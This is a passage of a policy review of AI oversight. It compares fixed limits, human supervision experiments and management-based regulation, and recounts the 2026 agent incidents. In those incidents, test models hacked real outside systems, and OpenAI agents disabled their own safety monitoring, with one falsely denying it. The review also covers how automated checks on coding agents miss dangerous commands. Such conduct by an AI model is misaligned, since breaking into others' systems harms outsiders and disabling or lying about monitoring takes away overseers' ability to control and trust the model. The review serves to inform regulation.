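Whether these limits held seems to have depended more on the sacrifice they required than on the strength of the original commitment. OpenAI could obey the Garante by giving up one national market for a month, and Anthropic had the resources for its ASL-3 safeguards. New Orleans repealed its ban when murders made keeping it look harmful, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment when it expected that a pause would let competitors get ahead. This record therefore gives little support to the argument that an early limit resists later pressure, at least for limits that the same council or company can undo with a vote or a new document.

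The evidence better supports the argument about outside checks. Anyone in Italy could see whether ChatGPT loaded, and reporters could find San Francisco's five requests in police files. But Anthropic itself struggled to tell whether its models had crossed some of its thresholds, and an outsider would have found it even harder.

It also helped when the enforcer was separate from the party under the limit, as the Garante was from chatbot companies and San Francisco's council was from the police. ASL-3 is an exception because Anthropic enforced those safeguards on itself, but they were also the ones it had defined in most detail and could put in place without anyone else's cooperation. These are only a few cases, and most of them attracted reporters, so they probably leave out failures such as a ban that a small town's police quietly ignore.

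## Do human supervisors catch AI mistakes?

A fixed limit fails when people evade it or lawmakers repeal it, but operator control can also fail when everybody obeys the law, because the person watching a system may not notice its mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that this person be able to override the system, but it can't ensure that they do so at the right moment. Experiments on how often people do have had mostly discouraging results, though these vary greatly with the task and the supervisor.

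### Policies that take supervision for granted

Governments adopted human oversight as a safeguard before they had much evidence that it worked. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and documents on tools that score criminal defendants or help officials decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Twenty of the 41, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Some of the others are stricter. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

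Green found two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He concludes that the vast majority of research supports this, and that policymakers rarely cited contrary evidence. When official documents did mention research on how people work with algorithms, they usually expressed doubts about it.

The second flaw follows from the first. If people wrongly believe that supervision works, it can make tools that an agency should not have bought seem legitimate. A welfare office can defend an unreliable scoring tool by pointing out that a caseworker signs off on every decision. When a decision is wrong, the caseworker may take the blame instead of the vendor or the managers who chose the tool.

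Green proposes *institutional oversight* of government algorithms, rather than abandoning them or letting them run unsupervised. He would require an agency to first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned supervision works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The agency could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, whoever supervises it.

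This proposal reverses the burden of proof. Most of the 41 policies let an agency use a tool as long as a person is involved, whereas Green would forbid the tool until the agency had shown that the person makes a difference. Few agencies could show that today. His proposal also covers only governments, and a private employer has no obvious public to ask for approval. But experimenters have since begun to collect the kind of evidence he wants.

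### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI in hiring and lending. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

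The applicants were real people, but the jobs and loans were made up. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They had also played a game in which each of them received a loan that tripled in value, then decided how much to repay. Each professional picked one applicant from each of twelve pairs of these people. A recruiter's pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and a banker's on how much a chosen borrower had repaid.

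Every profile listed the applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The researchers trained one kind of AI on all six characteristics and another on all but gender and nationality. Participants who had an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to that grade. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those whose AI was trained on all six characteristics that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

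| Group | Participants | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| AI denied gender and nationality | 474 | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| AI given gender and nationality | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants followed the two AIs equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore think they observed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

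Yet the unrestricted AI, which strongly favoured men, still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. These professionals rejected plenty of advice but did not filter out the discriminatory part. A supervisor who often overrules a machine is not necessarily a good one, because it matters which recommendations they overrule.

Withholding gender and nationality from an AI is a fixed design limit, much like forbidding a hiring tool to use race. The experiment therefore tested a fixed limit and human oversight together, and the limit did more to reduce bias. It removed the gender bias that supervisors of the unrestricted AI let through. It did not reduce the nationality bias, probably because that bias came partly from the participants. Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italians, and both could still see each applicant's nationality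 on the screen. A lawmaker could extend the limit by hiding nationality from the recruiter too, but the experiment did not test this.

The limit lowered the AI's accuracy in the researchers' own checks, from about 91% with the two characteristics to about 85% without them. The researchers did not keep separate data for a final test, so both figures may be too high.

Another caveat is that participants earned more for picking strong performers but nothing extra for being fair, and the average recruiter took home €6. A recruiter at work also has a career to protect and anti-discrimination law to consider. Still, the incentive was partly realistic. In follow-up interviews with thirteen participants, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and would put the company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance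 on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The Joint Research Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

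Recruiters in that experiment made twelve choices, while developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may face hundreds of decisions a day. The agent writes software and runs commands on the developer's computer, and in manual mode the developer must approve these actions first. In "auto mode", a separate AI model checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

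Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human reviewers with an automated check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

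The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the automated check would have let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's performance did not change with session length.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its plans. The setting also differed from real work because the testers used an environment built for the study and had no code or customers of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at stake might have read the prompt more carefully. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them somewhat more careful, but they didn't know what the evaluation was about.

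Data from ordinary use suggest that developers at work don't read every prompt closely either. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, so many people who could supervise the agent have decided not to. Users also approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action, but this is weak evidence by itself because most requests are harmless and even a perfectly attentive developer would approve nearly all of them.

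When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single permission requests. Part of the gap must come from there being more to dislike in a plan, such as an approach that would work but isn't what the developer had in mind. But a plan is also easier to judge than one of many command requests in an afternoon, because it arrives once, before the work begins, and concerns what the software is for, which the developer knows.

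Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

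Experienced users seem to supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of how people use the agent. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This resembles Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch. The numbers don't measure whether these users step in when it matters, though, and users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

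The automated check also has weaknesses. The commands in the experiment were plainly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

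In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the automated check let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That would be a fixed limit, because an agent without the password for the customer database can't delete it, whether or not the developer is paying attention.

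### Doctors reading knee scans

It is especially hard to pay attention to permission prompts, because they interrupt other work and almost never matter. By contrast, a doctor who reads a scan with an AI's help is doing their main job and can look at the same evidence as the AI.

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. In this *crossover* design, each clinician read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it, so the researchers could compare the two readings. Half the clinicians started with the AI and half without.

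The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. But in 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who had been right without help made a mistake by following the AI. These cases made up 45.5% of all errors in the assisted round.

The 45.5% figure that Bauer cites as an example of Article 14 failing sounds worse than it is, because it is a share of only the 290 mistakes the clinicians made with the AI. They made more than a thousand without it. The AI corrected clinicians about six times as often as it misled them.

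By the study's counts, the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those. The AI alone would have been right in about 91% of readings, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did separately. One likely reason is that the clinicians also had each patient's medical history and examination results, whereas the AI based its diagnosis on the scan.

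Training and warnings did not prevent the remaining errors. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system when its confidence was low. Clinicians still made mistakes by following it in those cases. All twenty clinicians they interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. An employer that relies on its recruiters' own reports of how carefully they check a tool would have the same problem.

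This was a laboratory study in which participants made one type of diagnosis 200 times with no patient present. Two of its seven authors worked for a medical AI company.

### Whether experts do better in their own work

The gap between catching two-thirds of errors and 13.6% suggests that the choice of participants and tasks matters. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found the same pattern in conflicting experiments on automation bias. Nine of the studies they reviewed found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. In the few studies that found the bias among experts doing realistic work, the evidence was much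 weaker.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people make less effort when they have nothing to gain from checking carefully. If so, Anthropic's paid testers would tend to catch fewer mistakes than a developer does at work. But thirteen studies is a small sample, and the experts differed from the online workers in knowledge as well as motivation.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial in real consultations, supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than it first appears. It compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who had none. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as strong evidence that physicians did not just adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the physicians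 would have written anyway, and the comparison does not measure how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

Experiments that deliberately give experts wrong advice are less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the most experienced 45.5%.

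Experience more than doubled the catch rate, but even very experienced radiologists missed over half of the errors in the kind of image they read for a living. The experimenters made the advice wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a commercial product, after first giving the radiologists a reason to trust it. Radiologists could come to trust a real product just as much after it had been right for months.

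Wrong AI feedback also misleads inexperienced people more in other kinds of imaging. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that wrong feedback on X-ray images lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both overall and among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that more senior training strongly protected against automation bias in a small simulation of breast-cancer assessments, but the researchers want larger studies to confirm this.

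Hiring has features of both the good and the bad cases. An experienced recruiter knows the job and has a stake in filling it well. But the recruiter has to predict how an applicant will perform, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they have to predict something than when they can check it. Recruiters almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, whereas a surgeon may eventually discover whether the ligament was torn.

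### Conditions that make supervision work

Supervisors are most useful when they know something that the AI does not. For example, a recruiter who has spoken to an applicant's former manager can correct the ranking tool where someone rereading the same CV may not be able to. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but when people were better than the AI at a task, working together beat both. *Confirmation bias* also reanalyses an earlier experiment that had seemed to show people supervising a language model well. It concludes that the participants probably succeeded in part because they knew some answers that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

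Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's also helps. Ziadeh and Knoche found that people relied more on AI when its recommendation came first, and decided more accurately when they could form their own view and then compare. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who used systems that simply gave them answers came to rely on them more over time, and later missed even obvious errors. The recruiter should therefore read the CV before the score appears. A vendor can easily build in this order, and an inspector can easily verify it.

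Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more to AI when an answer is hard to verify. Spatola adds that explanations help only under certain conditions, particularly when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when the user has a reason to look for faults.

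Arguments against an AI's answer may help supervisors catch mistakes more than arguments for it. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, an older language model that got 75% of them right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A recruiter told to "do some research" before approving a rejection could therefore become more confident in a bad decision.

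Supervisors need few enough decisions to think about each one. The coding testers' catch rate fell sharply after 50 prompts, and *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in medicine, says automation bias is strongest under time pressure and when a system has a record of high accuracy. A good system is therefore harder to supervise than a mediocre one, because long stretches without an error wear down attention. The same can happen to the safety driver of a self-driving car like the one in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. *MDEF-AI* also warns that clinicians may treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. If the ranking tool flags only doubtful cases for a recruiter to check, nobody may ever look at the applicants it confidently but wrongly rejects.

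One way to reduce the load is to withhold the AI's most harmful advice. Wang and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had given no advice on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. It would have misled them 41.7% less often and corrected them only 3.2% less often, and total errors would have fallen by 8.6%. The researchers did not test this on clinicians, and they used the same data to choose the 16 scans and to estimate the benefit, so the real gain could be smaller.

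Finally, someone has to measure how often supervisors catch mistakes. The clinicians' denials show that supervisors can't report this themselves, and the recruiters and bankers show that how often supervisors overrule the machine is a poor substitute. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and Anthropic's experiment shows that this is practical. An employer could test its recruiters by planting wrong scores, and would only have to remove them before they affected anyone.

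These conditions take time, and employers usually buy such tools to save time. Reading 400 CVs for five minutes each before looking at the scores would take over 33 hours, while approving the tool's rejections without checking them would take little more than an hour. As a compromise, the recruiter could read a random 40 CVs before seeing their scores, which would take three hours and twenty minutes. If the tool misjudges one applicant in ten, the sample has a 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%, chance of including at least one misjudged applicant. The recruiter may not recognise every such case, and the sample does nothing directly for the other 360 applicants. It can give the employer evidence that the tool needs fixing, but the employer then has to act on it.

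## Does making firms manage their own AI risks reduce harm?

Management-based regulation tries to make firms look for and fix faults in their own products and processes. American regulators applied it to factories and food processors long before anyone applied it to AI, so most of the evidence comes from those industries.

### Toxic chemicals and fruit juice

In the 1990s, 14 US states made manufacturing plants track certain toxic chemicals and look for ways to use and release less of them, but let each plant choose its own goals and methods. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that did not. The plants that had to plan cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it needed less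 solvent.

Bennear's earlier work gives a reason for caution. Speir recounts in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a 2007 review of a book on the subject, that releases at first seemed to fall much faster in the states with planning laws. But a closer look showed that those states had lower releases even before their laws took effect. Bennear's 2007 study compares changes in releases, which helps if the planning states started from a lower level, but helps less if their plants were already improving faster for some other reason.

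Free advice could be one such reason. Many states also ran hotlines, seminars, grants and awards to help plants pollute less. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that these programmes cut a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. Some programmes also charged filing fees or penalised plants that failed to report, but these measures changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. That is a bad sign for AI, where many harms are hard to monitor.

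Weight is also an imperfect measure of harm. A plant that replaced a tonne of a mild chemical with a few kilograms of a very poisonous one would seem to have improved.

A study of fruit juice comes closer to measuring harm. The US Food and Drug Administration requires juice processors to identify where contamination could occur, control those points and keep records, a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). In *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) analyzed official records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008 using *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the rule. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

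But the juice rule also sets a fixed limit, requiring processors to treat juice so that the most resistant relevant germ falls 100,000-fold. The study measures the effect of the whole rule, so it cannot show how much of that effect came from the plans.

Coglianese and Crum cite both studies in support of regulating AI through management, but add that good results are "never guaranteed". The studies support the modest claim that compulsory planning can reduce harm, but they don't show that it works better than a fixed limit. Speir describes research by Robert Kagan on fourteen pulp mills, where the largest improvements over time came from governments periodically tightening their pollution standards. But mills run by the most committed environmentalists released only a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills whose managers complied reluctantly. A law that requires managers to write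 plans can't easily create that commitment.

### Plans written for show

The National Academies, citing Bennear's study among other evidence, conclude that management-based rules seem to have reduced risk in some settings, but that the effect may be hard to sustain. A new planning duty can draw managers' attention to problems they had ignored. At some firms, planning becomes a paperwork exercise once managers have solved the easy problems. People in the offshore oil industry call it "pencil-whipping" when a firm documents its safety system at length while its workers do something else.

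Some firms also avoid the duty. The National Academies describe a study of chemical risk plans in which some smaller firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the regulatory threshold. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions, so the rule increased the danger it was supposed to reduce. An AI developer could similarly keep a model just below a legal compute threshold.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, use a two-stage model to explain when firms will plan and act without being forced to. A firm first decides whether to pay for a study of its risks, before it knows what the study will find. It then decides whether to carry out the resulting plan. The regulator can penalise a failure at either stage.

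Suppose that a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a danger to the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on fixing it. The expected value becomes:

0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

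A regulator that punishes firms only for ignoring dangers they know about can discourage them from looking for dangers. An AI developer faces this incentive when deciding whether to test for a dangerous capability, if finding it would delay a launch.

The regulator can respond by also penalising firms that don't look. If the study itself costs $50,000, looking leaves the firm $150,000 worse off on average, so the expected penalty for not looking has to exceed that amount. If inspectors catch only one such firm in ten, the fine must be more than $1.5 million. (The cost of the study and the chance of getting caught are invented.)

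Requiring firms to plan is enough when the remedies pay for themselves. Massachusetts relied on this in its toxic chemicals law, which required plants to write plans but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. But that figure is self-reported, and it could include plants that carried out only their cheapest project.

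Coglianese and Lazer think regulators usually have to enforce both planning and action. Their example is food safety, where customers who fall ill can rarely trace the contamination to a particular factory, so the factory doesn't face the full consequences of its carelessness. The same is true of the hiring tool, because rejected applicants seldom know that a bad score was the reason.

### How regulators get firms to follow their plans

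To enforce both duties, a regulator must see the data behind a plan, understand it well enough to tell whether the plan fits, and check what the firm does afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer suggest punishing firms that falsify data, protecting whistleblowers and measuring some of the data independently. Having inspectors on site is not enough. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it regulated, but a government audit found that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' HACCP plans.

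The offshore oil regulators that the National Academies studied use different methods. Before work begins in Britain or Norway, an operator must satisfy the regulator that its safety plan rests on rigorous analysis. British inspectors then spend days on a platform talking to workers and watching what they do, and Norway sends teams of specialists to operators' control rooms. This oversight takes a large expert staff, even though the two countries together have fewer than 500 offshore facilities.

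The American offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. It requires operators to hire independent auditors within two years of starting a safety programme and every three years after that. This means the government needs fewer staff, but the regulator still needs people who can judge whether the auditors are competent.

Regulators also have to decide how detailed a plan must be. If the law requires only "appropriate" procedures, an inspector can hardly prove that a firm's procedures are inappropriate. If it specifies every step, firms lose the freedom that planning was meant to give them. The American pipeline regulator has been adding detail because operators found its requirements ambiguous, while Britain and Norway have kept detail to a minimum so that operators take responsibility themselves.

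The National Academies base much of this on what regulators and firms told them, and don't compare accident rates with and without each method. Their advice on inspectors and auditors is plausible but has weaker support than the finding that planning laws can work.

### What AI developers must plan and publish

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is one of three sets of rules that now apply these ideas to the most advanced AI models. It requires large developers to publish risk frameworks and follow them, so it covers both of Coglianese and Lazer's stages. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it does not require independent audits, and the state does not approve the frameworks in advance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the fine in the invented example and very little compared with the revenue from a leading model.

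New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Developers that sign the safety chapter must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They have to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce those risks, so European officials should see more than the public does. In California, the public can read developers' frameworks but depends mostly on the developers' own account of whether they follow them.

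AI companies' safety frameworks have serious gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to say which capabilities would make them pause development, or to search systematically for unidentified risks.

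A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, since it may do more than it writes down, and a company could score high by writing a long, detailed plan that it doesn't follow. The missing numbers matter more than the total score because an inspector can't show that a company exceeded its own risk limit if the company never set one.

Competition may also weaken the plans over time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened some of their voluntary commitments. A law that requires a company to follow its published framework does not necessarily stop it from publishing a less demanding one.

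### The agent incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 gave an early indication of how well developers manage their own risks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

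Meta and Google had failures similar to the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment. Their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities, as management-based regulation calls for. The tests revealed dangerous behaviour, and the companies later worked out much of what had happened. Anthropic published an analysis that was unflattering to its own models. But the process failed to protect the outsiders whose systems the models entered. Anthropic's tests depended on the models being cut off from the internet, and nobody made sure that they were. An offshore inspector would recognise this gap between the written procedure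 and the equipment.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, which better monitoring would solve, or it noticed and was slow to tell the government, which calls for a reporting deadline.

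OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI detected the behavior but said it had no satisfying explanation for it. Without one, a firm doesn't know what to fix and can't complete its cycle of checking and correcting.

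Existing reporting duties would treat such events very differently. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers a loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, so a developer whose agent broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone would probably not have to report it on that ground. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

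### The European Commission's response

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission gained the power to fine such developers only in August, after most of OpenAI's 19 cases had occurred.

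The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover this testing. On this view, a developer that lets an unreleased model act freely on somebody else's servers may break laws against hacking, but not the AI Act.

The exemption has limits that may help the Commission. It does not cover models already on sale, so the Commission will need to establish which models were involved and when each was released. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The developers could reply that this phrase refers to deliberate trials, and that they had meant to run a simulation. That reading would oddly give a company that planned a real-world test more duties than one that ran such a test by accident.

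If the lawyers are right, the exemption leaves a large gap. Developers test their models for hacking ability because they don't yet know how dangerous the models are, and a regulator that can act only after release could not have acted when these incidents happened.

### Why nobody has measured the effect on AI harm

No study has yet estimated how much harm these duties prevent. California's law is less than a year old, New York's has not taken effect, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules for only four months. More time will only partly help, because the conditions that made Bennear's study possible are missing.

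Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without planning laws. A similar comparison is hard for AI because only a small number of companies develop the most advanced models, and most of them offer their products in both California and the EU, which leaves hardly any companies to compare them with. Many of them also had safety frameworks before the law required any, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of the legal duty from the effect of what the companies were already doing. The National Academies describe the same difficulty with international drilling firms. When the United States began to require safety management systems offshore, many of these firms already had them because of British or Norwegian rules.

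Serious incidents are also too rare for counts to reliably show a modest improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers have 20 serious incidents between them in an average year, and that the number falls to 15 after a new law. If the incidents are independent of one another, there is about a 16% chance of seeing 15 or fewer even if the law did nothing. Counting incidents can't show whether a law makes catastrophes less likely, because they may never have happened before.

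Requiring firms to report incidents also changes how many they report. American plants began reporting their toxic releases under a 1986 federal law, so researchers had figures from before most of the planning laws, but there is no such record for AI. If developers voluntarily report 19 incidents one year and then 40 in the first year of a law that requires reporting, they may have become more careless, or they may just be disclosing more incidents.

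Near misses would give researchers more data. The American offshore regulator has set up a confidential system for reporting them, partly to learn which small failures tend to precede disasters. From 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents, but its narrow definition of these incidents will exclude many of the most useful near misses.

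## What if AI outpaces the people supervising it?

A firm can only manage a risk that its staff notice in time and understand. Some AI systems act faster than anyone can respond, and some do work that their supervisors cannot judge. Fixed limits are a good way to handle speed, because engineers can often work out safe thresholds in advance. Capability is a harder problem, and some campaigners think the only safe answer is to ban the most capable systems.

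### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock-trading software outpaced the people supervising it well before language models became a concern. Knight Capital, an American broker, sent customers' orders to the exchanges through a program called a router. In 2005 the firm moved some of the router's code, which broke a function that nobody was supposed to use any more but that Knight had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some incoming orders triggered the broken function, which could not detect when it had filled an order and so kept sending more orders to the exchanges.

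In the 45 minutes after the market opened, the router sent more than 4 million orders, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212, according to the American markets regulator, the SEC (2013). The orders continued while Knight's technicians looked for the fault (Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*). By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others, as Courthouse News reported from the SEC's order. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

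Speed was only part of the problem. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff had little reason to treat them as urgent. The SEC also found that Knight lacked adequate written procedures for responding to a serious technical failure. When Knight reviewed its controls, it had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, instead of considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had a strong financial reason to manage this risk well, since it bore the loss.

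### Limits that act before people can

A *pre-trade limit* is a check that software applies to an order before the order reaches the exchange. The SEC's findings point to two that could have helped. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it and blocked the excess. It could also have capped the total money it put at risk. Knight had set capital thresholds for such a cap, but had not connected them to the system that sent the orders, so crossing a threshold did not block any orders. A threshold like that depends on a person noticing it has been crossed, so it is a form of operator control.

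Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, a hypothetical cap of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 81 seconds, had Knight connected one. If losses grew in proportion, Knight would have lost about $14 million. The technicians could then have taken all afternoon to find the fault and decide when to resume trading.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required Knight to have such controls. It requires brokers to have controls and procedures reasonably designed to limit the risks of their access to the market. The rule is largely management-based regulation, but the thresholds each firm sets are meant to work automatically. Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, and it agreed to pay $12 million.

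A *market-wide trading halt*, or circuit breaker, stops all trading when a share index crosses a set threshold, giving people time to find out what is happening before prices fall further. In *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) recommend circuit breakers as a model for AI. They would combine fixed boundaries between systems with manual overrides, and require several authorised people to agree before a system takes a high-risk action.

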